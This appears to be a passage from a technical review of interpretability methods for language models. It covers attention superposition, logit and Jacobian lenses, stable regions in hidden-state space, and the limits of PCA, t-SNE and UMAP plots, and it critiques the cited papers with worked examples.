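The new queries and keys give only a partial explanation, because training rewards them for reproducing the layer's output, whether or not they match the reasons the original heads attend somewhere. They are also as large as the original ones, and when He and colleagues reduced them below the original 64 dimensions, the reconstruction became much worse. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding a head's attention weights from one-dimensional matches. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added.

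### Whether behaviours are spread over several heads

These methods also provide evidence of attention superposition, in which several heads share a behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder whose features could each use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first kind to reach the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Behaviours may also extend across layers. One dictionary trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

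He and colleagues measured how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of each small head. About half the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. In their main text, they report that only about 25% of the small heads are spread over several original heads, which does not match this measurement.

Neither result shows that a behaviour cannot be understood from individual heads. If two heads perform the same behaviour, a transcoder limited to one head per feature needs two features to describe it. One of He and colleagues' examples, a unit that performs induction for the word "you", draws almost equally on two original heads, and both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several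 are viewed together. In 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### The cost of one-dimensional outputs

In all three methods, each unit writes along one direction. This separates the behaviours of a polysemantic head if their output directions differ, and it can combine a behaviour spread over several heads into one unit. Luger and colleagues object that it also breaks up behaviours that write in many directions. An induction head can copy almost any token, so these methods have to represent it as many separate units.

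Kissane et al. found hundreds of features that each predict a single token by induction. He et al. list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Such units are easy to interpret individually, but a picture of one does not show that it belongs to a general copying mechanism.

Grouping the units afterwards might help, since many of Jermyn and colleagues' induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads. But when they grouped features by these mixtures, the groups ranged smoothly from very small to very large, so there was no natural point at which to stop merging.

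*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. During training, an adversary looks at the pieces that seem unnecessary for a given text and removes the combination that most damages the output. The method has to find pieces for which the output survives this removal. It also splits the query and key matrices, so it can help explain where a model attends. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, one query piece and one key piece together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Most attention pieces span several heads.

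These pieces are one-dimensional too. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies stochastic parameter decomposition, an earlier version of the method, to a toy transformer that performs induction. The decomposition needed one piece for each of five matrices, but 11 for the value matrix that carries the copied content. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to merge pieces into larger components, but rarely used it because they could usually interpret the pieces individually.

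*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests a related method on a head that attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Removing the pieces that respond to "John" greatly weakened this attention when the name was John. The method found no such piece for "Mary", so its account of how the model handles names is incomplete.

Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to draw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes fine-tuning a language model so that each token attends to only a few others. The resulting heat maps are simpler, but they show the attention of the fine-tuned model, which may have different causes from the original's.

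Nobody has a complete list of a large model's attention behaviours to check these methods against. Luger and colleagues therefore suggest starting with heads that people can already partly understand. For the line-width head, a successful method would find three smaller heads, one for years, one for long words and one for line breaks, whose outputs add up to the original head's output.

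## Reading intermediate states by the tokens they lead to

Attention heads and feed-forward networks keep changing a hidden state until the last layer, and the output partition labels only final states. A researcher who wants to know what a model has computed by layer 10 can extend these labels to the hidden state there in two ways. One is to skip the remaining layers and apply the unembedding directly to that state. The other is to run the remaining layers and label the state with the token the model outputs. The two methods can label the same state differently.

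### Applying the unembedding early

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sends the hidden state after layer $l$ through the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x_i^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(x_i^{l})\big)$$

As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. A researcher can apply the lens after every layer to track how one position's hidden state moves between cells of the output partition.

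The residual stream makes the logit lens reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it works. All layers add to the same vector, so anything layer 5 writes along the token vector for "Paris" still counts towards "Paris" at the end, unless a later layer cancels it. But the logit lens misses information that layer 5 writes along some other direction and a later layer turns into "Paris".

### How much one head adds to a logit

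The lens combines everything the model has written so far. To isolate one head, write the last hidden state $x$ as a sum of the embedding and the outputs $c_k$ of all the components. With RMSNorm and no token biases, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \sum_k \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\; w_t\cdot(\gamma\odot c_k)$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, with the factor $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$ held at its value from the actual run.

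Removing the head would change the factor. Suppose a head in the last layer writes $(0, 3)$, the other components add up to $(2, 1)$, and the gains are 1. Tokens A and B again have the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

| | Logit with the head | Logit without it | Actual change from adding the head | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 3.79 | −1.90 | 0 |
| B | 1.26 | 0.63 | +0.63 | +0.95 |

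The head adds nothing along A's token vector, but it halves A's logit because it doubles the length of the hidden state, and the normalisation then halves everything the other components wrote. The head's direct contribution to the logit does not include this effect.

A head's direct contribution to a single logit can also look important when it isn't, because the softmax cancels any amount the head adds equally to every token's logit. Comparing the logits of two candidate tokens is safer. Here the head directly contributes −0.95 to A's logit minus B's.

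### Weight matrices as tables of tokens

A researcher can apply the same idea to a head's weights without running the model on any text. For tokens $s$ and $t$, define

$$T_{OV}(s,t) = w_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, e_s, \qquad T_{QK}(s,t) = e_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_t$$

The first table shows how much attending to $s$ would raise the logit of $t$, and the second shows how strongly $s$ would attend to $t$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people look only at the largest entries.

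Elhage and colleagues had read small attention-only models this way. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all the weights of full-size models, including the feed-forward networks, working mainly on GPT-2 medium. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to classify film reviews and translated the weight changes into tokens, which gave words that describe feelings about films. They also used the vocabulary to transfer a fine-tuned classifier's weights to a second model that had received only general training. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy on film reviews without further training.

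Dar and colleagues leave out LayerNorm on the grounds that it changes only a vector's size, which is not quite right because its mean subtraction and gains also change the direction.

A bigger problem is that the tables describe a head that reads raw token embeddings, which is only roughly true in the first layer. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" in Luger and colleagues' text about Zambia did so because an earlier head had written Zambian features at "a". A table entry for "Ivory" and "a" would not show this.

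### Why early layers are hard to read

At the start of the network, a hidden state contains little more than the current token. In a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, the logit lens will often return that token, because a token's embedding usually gives that token the highest logit. The result gives no information about the next token, even though it looks meaningful.

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in several models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and found the two largely perpendicular. Guha concludes that the network gradually moves its states from one set of directions to the other. An early state therefore contains the current token in a form that the unembedding cannot pick up.

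This comparison pairs each token only with itself, and a token rarely follows itself in text. A token's input vector could still point towards the output vectors of tokens that often follow it, and the lens would then show common continuations.

Brett measured how margins develop through the layers of Qwen3.5-4B by multiplying the hidden states at each depth by the unembedding. At each position in the text, Brett calculated a penalty that is high when the margin is small. The table compares the ranking of positions by this penalty with their ranking by the model's final loss.

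| Layers | Rank correlation with final loss | What the margins indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 4–20 | None | Nothing, since they are all close to zero |
| 24–28 | −0.29 | Positions with a low final loss tend to have smaller margins |
| 31–32 | 0.836 | Positions with a low final loss have larger margins |

In layers 24 to 28, larger margins measured this way tend to go with worse predictions rather than better ones. States that will lead to a good prediction often still lie near a boundary, and the last layers then move them away from it. The correlation is weak (−0.29), so the margin at any single position is a poor guide to how good the prediction there will be.

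Guha's finding cannot explain this pattern, because Qwen3.5-4B uses the same matrix for input and output. So shared vectors alone are not enough to make the middle layers readable. If Brett multiplied the states without normalising them first, part of the pattern could come from their lengths, because short states have small margins whatever their direction.

### Lenses with a fitted correction

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects each layer's hidden state $x$ by replacing it with $A_l x + b_l$ before normalising. Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the model's final prediction.

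This objective rewards the correction for guessing what later layers will do. Suppose a state encodes only that the text is about France, and such texts usually continue with "Paris". The correction can learn to output "Paris" at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved the capital, so a close match with the final prediction is not evidence that the state already contains that prediction.

The Jacobian lens corrects for later layers by measuring what they do to a small change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define one matrix per layer:

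$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{i'}^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x_i^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_l\,x_i^{l})\big)$$

The derivative measures how the last hidden state at position $i'$ responds to a small change at position $i$. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions $i'$ from $i$ onwards, so the lens shows words that a state tends to make the model output at any later point, not just as the next token. If the later layers added nothing, $J_l$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the result would be the same as the logit lens's.

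When Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead. In roughly the first third of the network it gave mostly noise, so this correction doesn't make the earliest layers readable either. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

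The stronger evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from experiments that change hidden states. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the states that a few lens directions could describe, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This shows that the directions matter to the computation as a group, but a particular list of words may still contain errors because $J_l$ is an average over contexts. If a direction makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the effects can cancel, and the lens then won't connect the direction with "Paris" in any context.

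### Running the rest of the network

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, kept the later layers and studied how their output changes as an early state moves. They took two prompts and recorded the hidden states $A$ and $B$ at the last position after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two states in place of $A$:

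$$x_\alpha = A + \alpha(B-A), \qquad d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(x_\alpha)\rVert$$

Here $F$ stands for the remaining layers before the unembedding, with the first prompt's other tokens in place. They calculated $d$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was", followed by either "very" or "in". Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet" after "very" and with "a" after "in". As the state moved from one prompt's state to the other's, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the two predictions followed much the same pattern. Janiak and colleagues call the parts where the output hardly changes stable regions.

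For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of", followed by "mist" or "dust", the distance grew almost steadily. They conclude that the two states probably lie in the same region. However, the plots divide every distance by its value at $B$, so even a tiny change fills the whole plot. A straight line rules out a sharp boundary between the states, but it doesn't show that their outputs are nearly the same.

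Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and sharpened during training, and OLMo-1B levelled off earlier than OLMo-7B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. In one Qwen2 model, states after the seventh layer gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

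Normalisation alone produces a mild version of this shape. If $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular and equally long, the direction of $x_\alpha$ turns twice as fast halfway between them as it does at either end. But untrained models normalise too, so normalisation can't explain why the curves sharpen with training.

To draw the regions, Janiak and colleagues took a plane through three states in OLMo-7B and coloured each point with a mix of red, green and blue, according to how closely its output matched that of each state. The colours blend smoothly at first, then form solid patches with sharp edges as training proceeds. In some planes, a patch seems to split in two.

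The boundaries depend on the rest of the text. When the prompts are unrelated, putting $B$ into the first prompt does not reproduce the second prompt's output, because the later layers still attend to the first prompt's other tokens. In the coloured planes, each colour comes from a run with a different prompt, so the picture overlays three maps.

Stable regions also differ from the cells of the output partition. The output is nearly the same everywhere inside a stable region, whereas crossing a cell boundary changes the top token but may barely change the probabilities.

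If ordinary states do lie on such flat parts, this is a problem for the Jacobian lens. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. Within a stable region that effect is small, even if a larger change in the same direction would cross a boundary and change the prediction. The normalisation step corrects for derivatives that are too small overall, but not for a direction whose effect appears only beyond the boundary.

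### Stable regions and linear pieces

Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces into which ReLU neurons divide a space, as in Mahajne and Moldwin's model. Qwen2's activation function is smooth and gives no exact linear pieces, so they counted sign changes in its gates instead. A gate is a number that scales a neuron's output, and a change in its sign is roughly equivalent to a ReLU switching on or off. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of an interpolation that seemed to cross a single region boundary.

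The count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where the gates switched. The last layer comes after most of the network, so its input changes a lot when the network's output jumps. All the gates could have switched at the jump and none in the flat parts. Counting the switches at every step, and in earlier layers, would show whether a stable region contains many pieces. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about size as indirect.

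### Whether a state's meaning is the region it falls into

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose that an intermediate state's meaning is the token that the rest of the network assigns to the region containing it. They argue that existing lenses lack a ground truth because each depends on something outside the model, such as the tuned lens's training data.

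Labeling an intermediate state by the token it leads to requires the label to depend on that state alone, but attention brings in information from other tokens. The Geometric Lens removes that influence by making every head in the remaining layers put all its weight on the current position. Each head then adds $W_{OV}\bar x$, and the lens's output is the model's prediction after the last layer.

Ma and Wolfinger tried the lens on "The capital of France is" in Microsoft's 32-layer model Phi-2. Between layers 20 and 25, the top token was "Paris" without the space that should come before it. The version with the space became the top token only in later layers. Neither the logit lens nor Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a separate prompt and reads the continuation, showed this intermediate stage. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model retrieves the right fact first and corrects the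 form afterwards.

They also wrote prompts that mention misleading cities. One describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. The models usually answered with a misleading city. Ma and Wolfinger then took each lens's top token at layer 20 as the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over sets of prompts about Paris, London and Berlin.

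| Model | Normal output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The Geometric Lens did best on average in every model, but the comparison left out the tuned and Jacobian lenses. It also gave the Geometric Lens an advantage unrelated to meaning, because from layer 20 on the lens stops the last position from attending to the misleading cities, which blocks the interference the prompts create. The results show that a state at layer 20 often contains enough information to produce the right city once the last position can no longer attend to the context, but not that the model had already selected that city and later switched to another. The stage with the missing space could also result from cutting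 off the context.

Forcing attention in this way also makes the model behave unusually. Under the Geometric Lens, a GPT-2 head that attends to the first token by default would instead write its OV circuit's output for the current position at full strength. Janiak and colleagues kept the original context, which gives different regions and possibly a different label for the same state. The model's weights determine a unique label only after someone has chosen how to treat the other tokens.

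The linear pieces contribute less to the argument than its wording suggests. One piece can contain several labels, because the logits vary within it and a cell boundary can cross it. The theorem about pieces also leaves out normalisation and needs an approximation for smooth activation functions. The lens does not need the pieces, since finding the top token only requires running the network. It defines a state's meaning as the model's next prediction without context. The next token is a poor description of a state that stores a fact about Michael Jordan for use twenty words later.

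Ma and Wolfinger go further and treat each cell of the output partition as a concept, with some concepts containing others. They score whether token $j$ contains token $k$, which for models without biases works out as

$$\tfrac12\,(w_j - w_k)\cdot w_k$$

Cells in a partition do not overlap, so a positive score cannot mean that $k$'s cell lies inside $j$'s, as their theorem claims. With only two tokens, $w_j = (3, 0)$ and $w_k = (1, 1)$, the score is 0.5, but $k$'s cell is the half of the plane outside $j$'s. Adding the same vector to every token vector also changes the score, although it changes no prediction. The score still picked out broader and narrower terms better than chance in Phi-2, with accuracies from 0.59 to 0.88, so it captures some regularity in the trained vectors.

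### From one token to a whole answer

All these methods label a state with one token. A final state determines the next token but not the one after it, because the model runs again to produce the second token, and its heads then attend to the hidden states at all earlier positions. So no partition of the space of final states can show which two tokens will follow.

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) coloured a plane through three final states of Qwen2-0.5B by the next token each point leads to. The states after "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future" fell in the cells for "jumps", "www" and a comma, respectively. For longer continuations, they divided the space of whole prompts. A prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each is a point in $md$ dimensions, and a region contains all the prompts that lead to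 the same continuation when the model always picks the most likely token.

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ continuations of length $n$. If each had a region, the average share of the space would be $1/V^n$. With 50,000 tokens, the average share would be one in 50,000 for a single token, one in 2.5 billion for two, and about one in $10^{47}$ for ten.

Regions cannot shrink forever, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose each number lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model cannot distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$. Meyer and colleagues show that the number of prompts it can tell apart is then at most

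$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

Each prompt leads to one continuation, so some continuations of length $n$ are out of reach once

$$n > m\,\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

If each number in a prompt vector can take 1,000 distinguishable values, then with $d = 768$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 490 output tokens per prompt vector. Beyond this limit, the share of continuations that any prompt can reach falls exponentially. Random sampling may still produce an unreachable continuation, but no prompt gives it a probability above one half.

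To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze several models and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make a model write a given text exactly. The search nearly always succeeded on texts up to a certain length, but failed on texts not much longer. This length was shorter for random tokens than for passages from books, but in both cases it grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors.

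The simplest form of the limit was 8 to 20 times the length reached with book passages. Accounting for the shape of the occupied space and for unequal cell sizes reduced this to 5 to 11 times. Part of the remaining gap may come from the search, which can fail to find a prompt that exists. Comparing the limit with book passages also makes the limit look tighter than it is, because the limit counts all sequences and most sequences look random.

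These prompt vectors can be any vectors, whereas there are only $V^m$ text prompts of $m$ tokens. Those prompts can lead to at most $V^m$ different continuations, so reaching every continuation of length $n$ takes prompts at least $n$ tokens long.

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of regions for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at about $10^{169{,}790}$. This counts all possible answers of 32,768 tokens, whether or not a prompt can reach them. Prompts of 100 tokens could reach at most about $10^{518}$.

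Since nobody can draw that many regions, Liang and colleagues calculate a height for each prompt $x$ instead:

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1\mid x) - \log P(y_2\mid x)\big)^2$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two most probable complete answers, so the height is the square of a margin between answers. Boundaries lie where the height is zero. Finding these two answers exactly would mean checking every possible answer, so the paper samples $K$ answers and uses the two most probable among them. It proves bounds on the error, which shrinks as $K$ grows.

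For long answers, $K$ may have to be very large. If the most probable answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003, and a program would have to sample nearly 38,000 answers to expect to see it once. Real prompts are separate points rather than a continuous surface, so exact ties almost never occur among them, and a map of prompts can show low ground near a boundary but rarely the boundary itself.

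A model that always chooses the top token may not write its most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.6 and with "Paris" with probability 0.4. After "The", it continues with "capital" or "answer", each with probability 0.5, and after "Paris" it always writes a full stop. The most probable complete answer is "Paris." with probability 0.4, since any answer starting with "The" has probability at most 0.3. But if the model always chooses the top token, it starts with "The". Meyer and colleagues' regions and Liang and colleagues' boundaries therefore divide the same prompts differently.

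Both divisions also treat any difference in wording as a different answer. "Paris." and "The capital is Paris." get separate regions, and a prompt that makes them equally probable lies on a boundary even when every likely answer names Paris. A useful map of a model's answers would first have to group those that mean the same thing, and a person or another model would have to do the grouping, since the output partition contains only tokens.

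## Flattening high-dimensional states into two-dimensional plots

A projection plots thousands of hidden states together, whereas a lens labels one at a time, so a reader can notice unexpected clusters, curves and outliers. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers in the field, treats such plots mainly as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests. The tests a pattern needs depend on what the plotting method is designed to preserve.

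### What each method optimises

PCA subtracts the average state from every state, then chooses perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ that make

$$\sum_i \big[(u_1\cdot x_i)^2 + (u_2\cdot x_i)^2\big]$$

as large as possible. By Pythagoras, the same choice minimises the squared distances between the states and the plotted plane. Because the sum contains squares, one very long state can take over an axis. Suppose 1,000 states have a variance of 1 in every direction, and one more state lies 100 units away. The variance along the direction of that state rises to about 11, so the first axis mostly separates one state from all the others.

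The other two methods concentrate on neighbours. For each state $i$, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that fall off quickly:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The program sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state, so that the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, equals a value the user chooses, usually 30. It averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of states to get $p_{ij}$. Points $y_i$ in the plot have their own similarities,

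$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},$$

and t-SNE moves the points to reduce the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. Placing two true neighbours far apart costs a lot. The exact distance between two unrelated groups hardly matters.

UMAP builds a weighted graph that links each state to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes others apart. To save time, it applies only a few randomly chosen pushes for each pull. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function* that, because of this shortcut, UMAP reproduces only which states are neighbours, not the graded similarities that its theory describes.

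| Method | What the plot keeps best | Settings that change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Distances along the directions of greatest variance | Centring, rescaling, which states to include |
| t-SNE | Close neighbours | Perplexity, strength of attraction, starting arrangement |
| UMAP | Close neighbours | Number of neighbours, minimum spacing, distance measure, starting arrangement |

The white space between clusters depends heavily on the balance between attraction and repulsion. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020), ordinary t-SNE plots 70,000 images of handwritten digits as ten clusters with narrow gaps. Multiplying the attraction by 4 shrinks the clusters, widens the gaps and groups 4, 7 and 9 together, and likewise 3, 5 and 8. At 30 times the attraction, all the clusters join up. UMAP's plot resembles the one with four times the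 attraction. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) gives a compatible explanation. UMAP in effect fixes a normalising constant that t-SNE calculates from the plot, and the much larger fixed value draws points closer together. A wide gap in a UMAP plot is therefore partly a product of the method.

### Plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues recorded vectors at six places in every layer: after each of the two normalisations, at the output of the attention heads, at the output of the feed-forward network, and in the residual stream after each addition. They used text from old books, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B. They name GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, but number its layers 0 to 11, as in the smallest GPT-2, so it is unclear which model the plots show.

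The main finding is that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupy separate regions in the middle layers, in both models and with both PCA and UMAP. The PCA plots show averages over many passages, which removes most of the variation within each group and makes any gap look clearer. The UMAP plots show individual vectors, so averaging can't fully explain the separation.

The separation could still arise simply because each kind of component adds a roughly constant vector to everything it writes, regardless of the text. To keep the origin in place, Ning and colleagues did not centre their data before PCA. Without centring, these constant vectors can dominate the first axes. Subtracting each component's average output before plotting would show whether anything else separates the groups.

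They also examined the very long states at the first position, which they left out of many plots. Almost any LLaMA token gets such a state when it comes first, even though the model adds no position vectors. These states become very long after the first few layers and lose that length in the last ones.

To show the effect of position, Ning and colleagues averaged states over passages and layers, reduced them to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2's positions trace a winding curve in every pair. This fits earlier work that found a helix in the model's position vectors, and it shows that the curve needs more than two or three dimensions. Smooth waves alone would be weak evidence of a special shape, since PCA also produces them from a long random walk through a high-dimensional space. LLaMA's early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud, and the pattern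 vanishes in the later components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether this pattern comes from rotary position embeddings or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows.

### Outliers that nobody could explain

A reviewer asked whether the UMAP plots were stable, so Ning and colleagues reran them. The split between attention and feed-forward outputs appeared in every run. But in three of six LLaMA plots, a few distant outliers squeezed the other points together, in one case severely.

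They traced the outliers of one run in the first 15 passages and found them in only two. In one passage, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors was the feed-forward output at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". The other passage had 137 outliers, all from the attention heads of one layer and nearly all at vertical bars. Other vertical bars in the same passage did not produce outliers.

The full stop and the bars almost overlapped in the plot. In the original space, the cosine between the full stop's vector and one of the bars' vectors was about 0.08, so those two were nearly perpendicular. Two points can overlap in a UMAP plot even if they share little except being unlike the other points.

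Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers almost every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings did not remove them. Vector length cannot be the cause, because UMAP compared the vectors by cosine, and none of the vectors was close to zero. Ning and colleagues reasonably conclude that their main pattern is stable, but stability across runs does not explain what causes the pattern.

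### One plot from very different data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. Adding the same number $C$ to every squared distance changes nothing, because a common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

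The softmax ignores a number added to every logit for the same reason.

Take two clusters in which points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters. Now give every point an extra dimension of its own and move it $\sqrt{500}$ along that dimension. Every squared distance rises by 1,000:

| | Within a cluster | Across clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
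| Shifted points | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and it is close to zero when clusters barely differ. t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters for a clustered dataset and for a shifted version whose points are almost equally far from one another. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has such impostors, with arbitrarily weak separation, at every perplexity. They built one for a set of 2,638 biological cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the plot of the real data.

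Nearly identical datasets can also produce very different t-SNE plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets with arbitrarily close squared distances between points that produce them. In a demonstration with 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of about 1% produced strikingly different plots.

Adding one point to a dataset can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all 400, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, points in a round cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the cloud's centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

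Their last theorem shows that in a t-SNE plot of many points, no outlier can stand apart from the rest by much more than 3.3 times their width (or 3.3 plot units, if the rest span less than one unit), however extreme it is in the data. Real plots rarely come near that limit. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

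These theorems compare possible outputs on constructed data, and they don't show that most published clusters are false. Earlier proofs guarantee that t-SNE will display round clusters that are far enough apart. t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all the squared distances, which can even help. Random variation in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and removing that amount may reveal a small but real difference. Hidden states contain a lot of this variation, so a t-SNE cluster may well be real and still account for a tiny part of the distances between states. UMAP lacks this exact invariance, but in experiments it produced similar plots for the cells and their impostor and was also unstable on nearly equidistant points.

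### Stable pictures of noise

Repeating a plot with different random seeds is the most common check. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The plots varied much more for some datasets than for others. For a dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

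Given a single round cloud of random points, UMAP drew dense and sparse patches that don't exist in the underlying distribution. The patches were nearly the same in every run, and the median of 1,000 aligned plots was almost identical to a single plot. Every run used the same random sample, so the chance clumps in that sample appeared in every plot.

Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest changing the data as well as the seed, by adding a little noise or leaving out some points, and then plotting each point's median position. Noise of 1% to 5% weakened the false patches without much effect on the usual quality scores. Larger changes preserved the overall layout better but damaged the small neighbourhoods that people use UMAP to see.

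### Carries in a sum

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), the choice of flattening method determines what a reader sees. Wen, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the final state from which the model predicts the fifth digit of the answer. That digit depends on the three digits in its column and on a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the right.

In the UMAP plot, the states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes. Each cluster splits into three strands according to the carry. Strands with the same column sum line up across neighbouring clusters. For example, if the column adds up to 1, the answer is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the carry, and the strands form a chain through those three clusters. Most of the states where the model makes a mistake lie in the gaps between clusters.

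A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the ten digits but not the strands. Its axes capture 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance, or about 18% together, so the strands must differ mainly in the other 82%. A t-SNE plot shows both the digits and the strands.

Wen and colleagues' logistic regression, a linear method, predicts the carry with 97% accuracy from the same states that PCA fails to separate. The carry is therefore available along straight directions other than the two of greatest variance. This suggests a simpler explanation for PCA's failure than the non-linear structure that Wen and colleagues infer from it. The choice between "cup" and "glass" can likewise depend on directions that barely affect the logits overall. Plotting the states along the directions that the regression uses would probably separate the carries without any curved map.

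### Whether t-SNE and UMAP confirm each other

t-SNE and UMAP both base their plots mostly on which points are nearest neighbours. When Böhm and colleagues replaced the weights in each method with a plain list of which points are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours, the digit plots hardly changed. Wen and colleagues consider the strands strong evidence of an intrinsic feature of the model because both methods show them, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used different information.

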